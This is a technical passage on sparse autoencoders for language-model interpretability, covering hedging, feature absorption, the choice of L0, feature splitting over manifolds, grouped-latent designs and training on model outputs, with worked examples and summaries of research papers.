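Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso also plotted the loss for a simpler SAE, which has no offsets and uses one unit vector $l$ as both encoder and decoder direction. The parent $f_p$ appears alone with probability 0.3 and together with its child $f_c$ with probability 0.1. Otherwise the activation is zero. The loss was lowest when $l$ was a mixture of the two features, and we can calculate that mixture.

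The reconstruction is $\hat{x} = (l \cdot x)\,l$, the projection of $x$ onto $l$. By Pythagoras' theorem the squared error is $\|x\|^2 - (l \cdot x)^2$. Averaged over inputs, this is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2 - l^{\top} M\, l$$

where $M = \mathbb{E}[x x^{\top}]$ is the second-moment matrix. With the parent as the first coordinate and the child as the second,

$$M = 0.3 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 0.1 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

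The first term, $\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2$, is 0.5 for any latent direction. The error is therefore lowest when $l^{\top} M l$ is highest, which happens when $l$ is the eigenvector of $M$ with the largest eigenvalue. That eigenvalue is $(0.5 + \sqrt{0.13})/2 \approx 0.430$, and its eigenvector points along $f_p + 0.30 f_c$. The error is then $0.5 - 0.430 = 0.070$, compared with 0.100 for a latent that points exactly along the parent.

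The pure parent has no error when the parent is alone and a squared error of 1 on every joint input. The mixture has a squared error of 0.08 when the parent is alone and 0.45 on joint inputs. Although the mixture never reconstructs an input exactly, its total squared error is 30% lower.

If the parent appears alone with probability $q$ and with the child with probability $r$, the angle $\theta$ between the best latent and the parent satisfies

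$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2r}{q}$$

The angle is zero only if the child never appears. When the child is rare, the latent contains about $r/q$ units of the child per unit of the parent. For the parent-and-child experiment in the table, where $q = 0.2$ and $r = 0.05$, the full formula gives 0.24, close to the quarter found in training.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that an L1 coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.1 did not move the minimum. A much larger coefficient would not help either. As the latent starts to turn from the parent towards the child, the squared error falls at a rate of $2r$ while the L1 norm rises at a rate of $r$. The penalty can cancel the fall in squared error only if $\lambda$ is at least 2, and at that level switching the latent off gives a lower loss.

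### The same case with the unsquared distance

Now replace the squared error with the distance itself, $\|x - \hat{x}\|$. When the parent is alone the error is $\sin\theta$, and on joint inputs it is $\cos\theta - \sin\theta$, for any direction between the pure parent ($\theta = 0$) and an equal mixture of parent and child ($\theta = 45°$). The average is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\| = (q - r)\sin\theta + r\cos\theta$$

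This curve bends downwards throughout that range, so its lowest point is at one of the two ends, never at the slight mixture that minimizes squared error.

| Parent alone / with child | Loss | Pure parent | Best direction under squared error | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 / 0.1 | Squared | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.150 |
| 0.3 / 0.1 | Unsquared | 0.100 | 0.154 | 0.212 |
| 0.1 / 0.3 | Squared | 0.300 | 0.046 | 0.050 |
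| 0.1 / 0.3 | Unsquared | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.071 |

With the original probabilities, removing the square moves the minimum back to the pure parent. If the probabilities are reversed, so that the parent usually appears with its child, removing the square instead moves the minimum to an equal mixture of the two, and the latent contains more of the child than it did under squared error. The minimum switches from the pure parent to the equal mixture at $r = q/\sqrt{2}$, when the child is present in about 41% of the parent's appearances.

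Minimizing the unsquared distance is like taking a median instead of the mean that squared error gives, so it fits the most common case exactly and leaves a large error on the rest. For the offset in the independent experiment, the average error along feature 2 becomes $0.2(1-\beta) + 0.8\beta$. This is lowest at $\beta = 0$, so the offset has no component along feature 2.

Statisticians have long used this property to protect estimates from outliers. *An Overview of Robust Subspace Recovery* (2018) relates the unsquared distance to the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to a set of data points. It also notes that the result does not depend on the choice of axes. Summing absolute errors over the coordinates would make the result depend on that choice.

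Lerman and Zhang (2010), in *lp-Recovery of the Most Significant Subspace among Multiple Subspaces with Outliers*, proved a general version of the contrast. They considered data spread over several subspaces, where the most significant subspace has more weight than all the others combined. For a single latent the subspaces are lines, one for the parent alone and one for the parent with its child. Minimising the distance raised to a power of 1 or less almost certainly recovers the most significant subspace, given enough data. If there is more than one subspace, minimising with any power above 1, including the power of 2 used in squared error, almost certainly misses it by some distance.

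The theorem assumes that every data point has the same length, which would put the switch in our example at 50%. Joint inputs are longer in our example and so count for more, which lowers the switch to 41%. The theorem also concerns one subspace fitted to all the data, whereas an SAE has thousands of latents that fire on different inputs. But its condition is hard to meet in language, because a feature such as "noun" always appears with some particular noun and so may never appear alone.

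### Training SAEs on the unsquared distance

Training on the unsquared distance can also get stuck in a local minimum. If the parent appears alone on 35% of inputs and with its child on 20%, a latent pointing along the parent alone has a lower loss (0.200) than one pointing along an equal mixture of parent and child (0.247), but the mixture is a local minimum. Some of the researchers who identified hedging therefore trained on squared error first, to bring the latent near the right direction, and switched to the unsquared distance partway through, a method they called snap loss.

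Snap loss recovered feature 1 exactly in the parent-and-child, correlated and anti-correlated experiments, and left the offset at zero. The group then trained five latents on 20 features with random correlations. Five uncorrelated features were each active on about 25% of inputs, and the other 15 on about 10%. Squared error mixed the rarer features into all five latents, and snap loss greatly reduced this mixing. When the group made the rarer features active on 15% of inputs, snap loss no longer prevented the mixing.

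The unsquared distance also failed on a parent that never appeared alone. This parent had 14 children, each active on 2% of inputs, and was present whenever at least one of them was. The single latent learned a small component of all 14 children. The unsquared distance works only when there is a common case to fit exactly, and here no case was common enough because the parent's appearances were split evenly among the children.

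The group found no benefit on a real language model. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents on squared error and on the unsquared distance, and Matryoshka SAEs on those two losses and snap loss. L0 ranged from 20 to 80, with five random seeds per setting. They saw no clear difference between the losses on SAEBench's measures of absorption, sparse probing and how well latents separate concepts. The losses also gave the same trade-off between L0 and variance explained in smaller SAEs. The group concluded that hedging in real SAEs is either too strong for snap loss to correct or too weak to notice.

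This result is more relevant to choosing a loss than the successes in toy models, because the toy models satisfy the condition that the unsquared distance needs. It does not rule out squared error as a cause of hedging, since SAEBench has no direct test for hedging and SAEs trained with the unsquared distance can hedge too.

The unsquared distance is at least practical to train on. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) used it with an L1 penalty to train SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model, over about 2 billion tokens. One argument for it, unrelated to hedging, is that its balance with the L1 penalty does not depend on the scale of the activations. If all activations double in size, the unsquared distance and the L1 penalty both double, whereas squared error would quadruple.

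### Measuring hedging in language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers cannot directly check whether a latent contains components of other features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso instead looked at how existing latents change when they add latents to an SAE. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that had no latent of its own, it should lose that component once a new latent takes over the feature.

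Their measure, the hedging degree, starts from an SAE with $L$ latents. They add $N$ new ones and continue training, and also continue training the original SAE on the same tokens. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between latent $i$'s decoder direction in the extended SAE and in the original. The hedging degree is

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big( \|P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\| - \|P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\| \Big)$$

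where $P_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the space spanned by the new latents' decoder directions, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ projects onto the space spanned by $N$ random directions. A positive value means that the old latents changed along the new ones more than chance would explain. The measure uses decoder directions because absorption changes the parent's encoder direction and leaves its decoder direction alone.

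The experiments used L1 and BatchTopK SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B, and the results were checked on Llama 3.2 1B. Each SAE was trained on 250 million tokens, then given 64 new latents and trained on 250 million more. Hedging degree was far higher in the narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was above zero in every SAE. It varied little between layers. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than L1 SAEs, possibly because the L1 penalty discourages mixing between positively correlated features.

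The theory predicts the fall with width, but the measure probably exaggerates it. Adding 64 latents widens an SAE with 128 latents by 50%, but one with 65,536 by only 0.1%. The new latents can take features from only a limited number of old ones, so the average change per old latent would shrink in a wide SAE even if every latent hedged as badly as before. Hedging degree also depends on $N$, and for an SAE with 8,192 latents it rose until $N$ reached about 250.

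Random directions are also an easy baseline to exceed, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Even without hedging, new latents and the changes in old ones would both tend to follow those directions. But the gap between the measured overlap and the random baseline can be large. In a separate run, members of the group grew an SAE on Gemma 2 2B from 64 latents to 512, in steps of 64. About 40–50% of the change in the existing latents lay in the space spanned by the newest ones, compared with about 2% for a random space of the same size.

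Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found an example of hedging in an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They added one latent, whose direction represented style sheets, and ranked the old latents by how much of that direction each had lost. The latent for the HTML attribute "rel" had lost the most. Web pages use "rel" to link style sheets and other kinds of file, so this looks like a parent latent that had mixed in its most common child. Because the ranking picks out the most affected latent, this example illustrates hedging but doesn't show how common it is.

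*HiPACE* uses a quicker check for hedging. For 50 families of related words, it compares the encoder and decoder directions of the latent that fired most strongly on each family in an SAE for Pythia-160m. The median cosine similarity was 0.94, which the paper takes as a sign that hedging was not distorting its results. But hedging adds the same component to both directions. In the worked example, the latent contains 0.30 of the child per unit of parent, and its encoder and decoder directions are identical. High similarity between the two directions is therefore evidence against strong absorption, but it is little help in detecting hedging.

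### Too few active latents

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still hedge if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) demonstrated this in *Sparse but Wrong* with five features, each active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away, and the latents for the other four features each mixed in part of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, those four latents included a negative component of it instead.

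We can see why in a smaller case. Two features each appear alone on 15% of inputs and together on 10%, and an SAE has two latents, only one of which may fire per input. If both latents are pure, meaning each represents a single feature, the SAE drops one feature whenever both are present, and the average squared error is 0.100. Now let the first latent stay pure and the second also reconstruct the inputs that contain both features. Fitting the second latent is then the same problem as fitting the single latent above, with $q = 0.15$ and $r = 0.1$. Its best direction contains half as much of the first feature as of the second, and the average squared error falls to 0.050. Under the unsquared distance, the pure latents would do slightly better, with an average error of 0.100 compared with 0.106 if the second latent mixed the features equally.

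*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a forum post, reports the same effect with 20 features, of which about five were active at a time. The strength of each feature varied between inputs to keep absorption from affecting the result. An SAE trained with an L0 of 4 had a squared error of 0.42, compared with 0.53 for the correct SAE cut down to four active latents.

The correct SAE's disadvantage in squared error grows as the L0 falls further below its true value. In a larger test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 50 randomly correlated features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct features. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAE explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one, although its latents barely resembled the true features. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting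 reconstruction error against L0. On such a plot, a method that found the true features would look worse than methods that learned incorrect ones.

Negative mixing may be the more damaging kind in practice, because most pairs of topics in language rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of the "Harry Potter" feature because the two subjects rarely appear together.

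Hedging degree captures little of this mixing. It rose only slightly in BatchTopK SAEs with a very low L0, and width had a much larger effect. The measure detects components that leave existing latents when new ones are added, but adding latents does not help an SAE that already has one for each feature and cannot use them all. Such an SAE can therefore have a low hedging degree even when it mixes features heavily.

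### Finding the right L0

If an SAE's latents match features, most of them should be close to perpendicular to any given activation, because most features are absent from it. Latents that mix many features will overlap with activations that contain any of those features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso turned this into a score, the *n*th decoder projection:

1. Take a batch of $B$ activations, subtract the decoder's offset from each, and compute the dot product of each with every decoder direction.
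2. Sort all of these values together, from largest to smallest.
3. Read off the value at position $nB$, where $n$ is well above any plausible L0. About half the SAE's width works well for language models.

A low score suggests clean latents. In the model with 50 features, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both tested values of $n$. The average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions was also lowest there.

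They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, at many values of L0. The score rose steeply as L0 fell below about 200. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the score was lowest at an L0 of about 200–250. Sparse probing performance, on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, also peaked at an L0 near 200. This agreement is the best evidence that the score measures something useful, because the probing tasks use labelled concepts and the score does not.

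Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100. If the estimate is right, many of them are well into the range where squared error favours mixed latents. The tests of snap loss used an L0 of 20 to 80, so mixing caused by too few active latents may have hidden any benefit. Nobody appears to have repeated these tests at an L0 of 200.

The score is better at ruling out a low L0 than at identifying the best one. For layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, it is almost flat above the bend, and its lowest point lies somewhere in that flat stretch. Using the score also requires training a series of SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models. Even with the right L0, if a language model has more features than the SAE has latents, the leftover features will still be mixed into those latents.

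Too high an L0 causes a different problem. When more latents can fire than there are features present, many sets of directions can reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the true directions have no lower squared error than the others. In the model with 50 features, an SAE with an L0 of 18 mixed some features but learned many correctly, while an L0 of 5 damaged every latent. The forum post also reported some broken latents at a high L0, but no systematic mixing of correlated features.

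In a language model, the same L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma 2 2B, most latents overlapped with arbitrary activations even less than at an L0 of 200, but another group overlapped strongly. JumpReLU SAEs performed better at a high L0, probably because each latent learns its own firing threshold. In the toy model, their L0 also stayed near the true value over a wide range of sparsity coefficients.

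Because the two errors are unequal, it is safer to approach the right L0 from above. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered one SAE's L0 from 20 to the correct value of 11 during training, and it learned the true features. They raised another SAE's L0 from 2 to 11, and it still had many wrong latents at the end of training. Absorption also tends to fall as L0 rises, which is another reason not to start low.

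Training on several values of L0 might avoid having to find the right one. In the forum post, an SAE trained on the sum of two squared errors, one computed with too few active latents and one with too many, recovered all 20 features once the two errors were balanced correctly. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) trains an SAE to reconstruct well with every number of active latents up to a maximum $k$. This makes one SAE usable at many levels of sparsity, but the training also includes all the low values of L0 at which squared error favours mixing, so the weight on those values is likely to matter.

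## Feature splitting: how squared error divides latents among features

A wider SAE should hedge less, because some features that lacked a latent now get one. But widening also divides features that already had a latent. Whether an additional latent represents a missing feature or divides an existing one depends on which lowers the training loss more.

### What splitting looks like

Bricken and colleagues examined the three base64 latents that replaced a single one when they first widened their SAE. One fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third fires on strings that decode to ordinary text, a pattern they found only after decoding them. The letter and digit latents promote nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives much less weight to digits, because the tokeniser would have joined two adjacent digits into one token. The split therefore revealed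 a difference in how the language model treats letters and digits in base64, which nobody had been looking for.

They saw the same refinement in technical writing. The narrow SAE has a latent for "the" in mathematical text, which promotes words such as "denominator" and "remainder". A wider SAE has one for "the" in machine-learning text, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier". Some latents in the wider SAEs combined parts of several latents from narrower ones, so the refinements did not form a neat tree.

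Chanin and colleagues counted splits using *k*-sparse probing, the step of their absorption test that finds a letter's own latents. This method trains a classifier on $k$ latents, and each further latent that raises the F1 score by more than 0.03 counts as another piece of the concept. In the SAE with separate latents for "l" and "L", using both gives a clearly better classifier for the letter than using either one alone. For the letter N, the score hardly changes as $k$ grows. Across the Gemma Scope SAEs, splits were more common at a low L0.

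This measure works best when a concept is split into a few large pieces. Suppose a concept is spread evenly over 100 latents, each of which fires on a different 1% of the concept's cases and never fires when the concept is absent. Going from one latent to two raises F1 from 0.020 to 0.039. That increase is below the threshold, so the measure would not detect the split.

The split between "l" and "L" is harmless and uses only one extra latent. Splitting does more damage when the language model doesn't use the distinction, because the latents then describe the data more finely than the model does. A latent that covers part of a common feature also can't represent a rarer one, which then stays missing or leaks into other latents through hedging. Inspecting the split latents doesn't reveal this problem.

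### Where an additional latent goes

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of allocating latents to features. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared error on an input is then the sum of the squared errors on the features present in it. The sparsity penalty adds up in the same way, so the average loss is

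$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here $p_i$ is the fraction of inputs that contain feature $i$, $n_i$ is the number of latents allotted to it, and $N$ is the width of the SAE. $L_i(n_i)$ is the lowest average loss, including the sparsity cost, that $n_i$ latents can achieve on the feature when it is present. One more latent for feature $i$ lowers the total by

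$$p_i\,\big[L_i(n_i) - L_i(n_i+1)\big]$$

and the best place for an additional latent is wherever this product is largest.

For a feature with a single direction and strength $a$, the first latent removes a squared error of $a^2$ whenever the feature is present. Ignoring the penalty, a latent for a feature of strength 3 on 1% of inputs therefore reduces the average squared error as much as a latent for a feature of strength 1 on 9%. This reduction does not depend on what the model's later layers do with the feature. The argument against squared error is that it directs latents to frequent, high-variance features whether or not the model uses the distinctions they draw. Training on the model's output would reward a distinction only if it changed the predictions, so it offers a test of this argument.

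However, squared error alone does not make a single-direction feature split. Once such a feature has a latent, a second one removes no further error. If all features were single directions, $N$ latents would represent the $N$ features that reduce the loss most, one each. A feature splits only if more latents keep reducing the loss after the first. Feature manifolds, which vary along a curve or surface in several dimensions, have this property. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

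### A circle against a rare feature

Suppose a circular feature of radius 1 is present on 10% of inputs, with every angle equally likely. The SAE covers it with $n$ evenly spaced latents, and only the nearest one fires. An input at angle $\varphi$ from that latent's direction leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$, which is close to $\varphi^2$ for small angles. The angle is never more than $\pi/n$, so the average error is

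$$L(n) \approx \frac{n}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi/n} \varphi^2\, d\varphi = \frac{\pi^2}{3n^2} \approx \frac{3.3}{n^2}$$

The competing feature has a single direction and a strength of 1, and it is present on one input in 100,000. Its first latent would remove a total squared error of 1 per 100,000 inputs. The table gives the squared error removed per 100,000 inputs by latents added to the circle.

| Latents on the circle | Squared error removed per 100,000 inputs |
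|---|---|
| From 5 to 6 | 402 |
| From 10 to 11 | 57 |
| From 20 to 21 | 7.6 |
| From 39 to 40 | 1.07 |
| From 40 to 41 | 0.99 |

The circle gets 40 latents before the rare feature gets its first. This allocation is the same even if the model never distinguishes neighbouring angles on the circle, or if the rare feature is the one an auditor needs.

These numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism. The gain from another latent falls as $1/n^3$, so if the competitor were 100 times rarer, the circle would get fewer than five times as many latents before the competitor got one. One circle therefore takes up few of the latents in an SAE with a million. Surfaces of higher dimension can take up many more. With the same tiling, the error on an $m$-dimensional surface falls roughly as $n^{-2/m}$, so doubling the number of latents on a six-dimensional surface removes only about a fifth of the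 error and leaves the rest for further latents to reduce.

Michaud and colleagues work out the consequences for a whole SAE. They assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. The best allocation gives each feature a number of latents proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the width. If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, that number grows only as

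$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, an SAE ten times wider finds only five times as many features. Even a single manifold can reduce the number of features found. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold on which the loss fell slowly, and every other feature had a single direction. An SAE with 100 million latents found about 3 million features in that simulation.

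Better optimisation or more data would not necessarily prevent splitting. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, analyses the population objective, the loss averaged over the distribution of inputs. The analysis depends on how much of the remaining error lies far enough along a candidate direction to exceed the sparsity threshold. This objective favours merging and splitting even before any latent has been chosen. Absorption arises sequentially, because each selected direction changes the error left for the next one. Selection order cannot fully explain absorption, however, because the absorbing solution in the parent-and-child toy model also has the lowest loss after training.

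### Whether real SAEs do this

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open, and their experiments give mixed evidence. When they trained L1 SAEs on a circle of fixed radius, the loss kept falling slowly as the number of latents grew into the dozens. On hollow spheres in higher dimensions, it could take at least 10,000 latents for the loss to level off, with $\beta$ at about 0.05 in six to eight dimensions.

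When the distance from the centre also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against runaway tiling, because features in real models vary in strength.

This is probably because each latent in a ReLU encoder fires on everything beyond a flat boundary. On a circle of fixed radius, that boundary can cut off a short arc, so the latent can fire for only a narrow range of angles. If the radius varies, the same boundary cuts off a wide arc at large radii and nothing at small ones. TopK SAEs may avoid this problem because they compare latents with one another, and scaling up a feature that appears alone need not change which latent responds most. The experiments did not test this, since they covered only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs.

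Michaud and colleagues also tried to estimate $\alpha$ from how often latents fire in some Gemma Scope SAEs. On a log-log plot of frequency against rank, they measured slopes between −0.57 and −0.74, which they interpreted as an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7. But under their definition of $\alpha$, the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these values would make $\alpha$ negative, and a wider SAE would keep learning new features. Firing rates are also a poor guide to feature frequencies because absorption and tiling distort them.

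If many latents tiled one low-dimensional manifold, their decoder directions would be close together. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a near-identical neighbour. Some of these SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the SAE that Michaud and colleagues checked, those neighbours never fired. Near-identical pairs were more common in an SAE trained on the image model Inception-v1, although those pairs could be duplicates rather than latents tiling a manifold.

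More recent evidence shows that real SAEs do spread manifolds over many latents, though less than in the simulation. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five SAE designs, including L1, TopK and Matryoshka, on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, age and colour, they added latents one at a time to see how many they needed to reconstruct each manifold. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions that the manifold occupies. Latents covered overlapping regions, and several were partly redundant. When the concept was the calendar year, most SAEs had some latents that tracked the final digit, firing once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

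This confirms that splitting happens to concepts the model represents as continuous. The distinctions in that layer also affect the model's output, since moving an activation along a manifold smoothly changed the probabilities of the relevant words. The experiment did not measure whether rarer features were left without latents as a result.

### The case for sparsity pressure

The circle in the worked example needed 40 latents only because one latent could fire at a time. If two can fire, four latents pointing along the positive and negative axes of the plane reconstruct every point with zero squared error, and a fifth cannot reduce it further. The reason to tile the circle with more latents must therefore be the pressure for fewer latents to fire at once.

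An L1 penalty can favor tiling even when there is no hard limit. With four latents, the average L1 norm on the circle is $4/\pi \approx 1.27$. With a fine tiling it is about 1, because a single latent points almost directly at each input. If $\lambda = 0.1$, a tiling of about a dozen or more latents has a lower total loss than the four-latent solution, despite its slightly higher squared error.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, makes the argument general. Suppose several latents with different unit directions $d_j$ fire on an input, with activations $z_j$. Replace them with one latent that points exactly at their sum. The reconstruction is unchanged, but the L1 norm falls, because

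$$\Big\|\sum_j z_j d_j\Big\| < \sum_j z_j$$

If latents are plentiful, the dictionary with the lowest loss therefore has a separate latent for every direction in which data lie, and splitting continues as the SAE widens. It stops only when the remaining error on every input is small compared with the penalty. As with absorption, the choice of distance could not affect the comparison.

Dorrell also explains why hierarchies split. In an optimal dictionary under an L1 penalty, no latent fires only when another is active, so the dictionary cannot contain both a "labrador" latent and a "dog" latent that fires on every dog. Either specific latents replace the general one, which is splitting, or the general latent stops firing on labradors, which is absorption. Jin and colleagues likewise treat the two failures as forms of the same redundancy. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in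 an SAE for GPT-2 small and found none that broke the condition on text like the SAE's training data. This supports the theory, but an SAE can satisfy the condition without being optimal.

A hard limit has a similar effect. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves a lower bound on the number of latents needed to reconstruct a feature that fills $d$ dimensions, when at most $k$ latents may fire for it. If $k < d$ and no error may exceed $\varepsilon$, the number is at least proportional to

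$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

For the circle, with $d = 2$ and $k = 1$, halving the permitted error at least doubles this bound. With $d = 8$ and $k = 2$, halving the error multiplies the bound by eight. Once $k$ reaches $d$, however, $d$ latents are enough for an exact reconstruction. Most SAEs allow dozens of active latents, so they could use two for a circle, but all the features in the input share that limit.

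An experiment in the same paper changes the L0 limit while keeping squared error as the training loss. It uses synthetic data with known features and counts how many latents of a TopK SAE account for 90% of what the SAE contributes to each feature. For features with 16 dimensions, the count was 31.8 at an L0 of 64 and 646.8 at an L0 of 32. For features with four dimensions, it stayed near 8. At the looser limit, both counts are close to two latents per dimension, the level at which tiling stopped in the experiments with varying radius. Reconstruction was also worse at the tighter limit, so the experiment doesn't compare the two limits at equal error.

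Raising L0 does not remove the problem entirely. Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on sums of four artificial manifolds at a time. When few latents could fire, unrelated groups of latents each represented fragments of a manifold. At a moderate limit, a compact group covered each manifold. At a high limit, many redundant latents fired on the same point, which fits the earlier observation that squared error does little to select the true directions when too many latents may fire.

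Squared error still determines which features get divided first, since it sets how much each improvement in reconstruction lowers the loss. Another distance would weight these improvements differently, but it would not necessarily favour rare features. Suppose the circle and the rare feature never appear together or with anything else, and replace squared error with the unsquared distance. The average error on the circle becomes about $1.57/n$, and the rare feature gets a latent only after the circle has 125, instead of 40. Squaring shrinks small errors further, so it reduces the incentive for very fine tiling.

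The evidence therefore favours sparsity pressure as the reason autoencoders learn specific latents, while squared error determines how many each feature gets. Bricken and colleagues suspected early on that their L1 penalty might push too far towards sparsity. They saw hundreds of latents for "the" in different contexts and considered whether the model instead combined a general "the" with a separate representation of the topic. But they thought the model probably does use some context-specific features, because these allow sharper predictions than adding two general ones. If so, some splits are correct, and an objective that prevented all of them would hide part of what the model does.

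*Priors in Time* (2025) argues that splitting can also result from SAEs treating the activations for successive tokens as independent. The structure of language over time violates this assumption.

All the arguments from the objective also assume that training finds near-optimal solutions. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested this with 200 L1 SAEs on synthetic data containing 256 known features in 64 dimensions. The theory for two features predicts that a parent and child feature will merge, but no SAE merged any pair by the study's strict definition, and none recovered all the features. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most of their latents matched no feature well, and the proportion of latents firing was 10 to 28 times the true proportion of active features. Doubling the training time at one setting changed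 almost nothing.

Splits appeared only at the one setting with 512 latents instead of 256, in 5 of 20 runs. Plascencia counts a split when two latents both point almost exactly along the same feature, so these were near-duplicates, not the specialised latents seen in SAEs trained on language models. The SAEs were also basic, with no method for reviving dead latents. Even so, the result is a reason to use trained SAEs to test predictions about the lowest loss.

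### Giving a feature a block of latents

If the trouble is that sparsity pressure counts every latent separately, one remedy is to count groups instead. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes such a design, called SASA. It divides the latents into $K$ groups of $r$ and keeps the $s$ groups whose activations have the largest norm. All latents in a selected group may be active at no extra cost, so a circular feature can use two dimensions of one group. The loss is

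$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_{\dim} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \|D_k E_k\|_*$$

where $E_k$ and $D_k$ are the encoder and decoder of group $k$. The second term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. It shrinks dimensions that a group does not need, so one group can serve a simple feature and another a complicated one.

The reconstruction term is still squared error. The paper proves that, for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, the loss is lowest when one group represents the whole feature, provided the group is large enough and the second term is not too strong. With an L1 penalty on individual latents instead, adding a direction to a complete set of perpendicular ones lowers the loss whenever the penalty is weak enough for all of them to be active on some inputs. This happens because the penalty shrinks each activation, which leaves an error along every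 axis, and a diagonal latent can reduce several of these errors at once. The proof for the L1 penalty does not cover TopK.

The paper compares SASA with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. Each SAE had 24,576 latents, with about 120 active per token. SASA divided its latents into 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active per token.

| Measure | Best of the three standard designs | SASA |
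|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Full absorption, first letters | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Mean absorption, ten concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in telling family members apart | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy of written explanations | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The concept families include weekdays, months, colours and animals. For the fourth measure, a classifier tried to identify the member of a family, such as the specific weekday, from either one SASA group or up to six ordinary latents. Both inputs had the same number of decoder directions, so the gain suggests that a group keeps together information that other SAEs spread across several latents.

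The family absorption result is harder to interpret because the test scores whole groups in SASA but individual latents in the other designs. Cutting the group size from six to two raised SASA's score to 43.4%, close to that of the best standard design. The first-letter test scores individual latents in every design. On that test, the same cut raised mean absorption from 11.3% to 13.9%, so SASA lost little of its advantage.

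These gains come with worse reconstruction. The drop from 99.7% to 98.7% means that the damage to the model's predictions is about four times as large. The groups are also harder to describe in words, as the last row of the table shows. A group can also join concepts that a user might want to keep apart. For example, one group in the GPT-2 SAE responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions within it.

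## Training on the model's output instead of its activations

SASA changes which latents can fire together, but it still trains on squared error, which ignores how much an error affects the model's later layers. Several methods therefore train SAEs on the model's predictions. These SAEs damage the predictions much less for the same number of active latents. There is less evidence that their latents match features better. In the one direct comparison, training on the output from start to finish made absorption worse.

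### Errors of equal size with unequal effects

In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original, so the squared error was identical. Over two million tokens, the SAE reconstructions gave a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, depending on the layer. Shrinkage did not explain the gap, which remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of only one token per text. On many tokens the reconstruction raised KL divergence about as much as a random point did, but on others it raised it far more.

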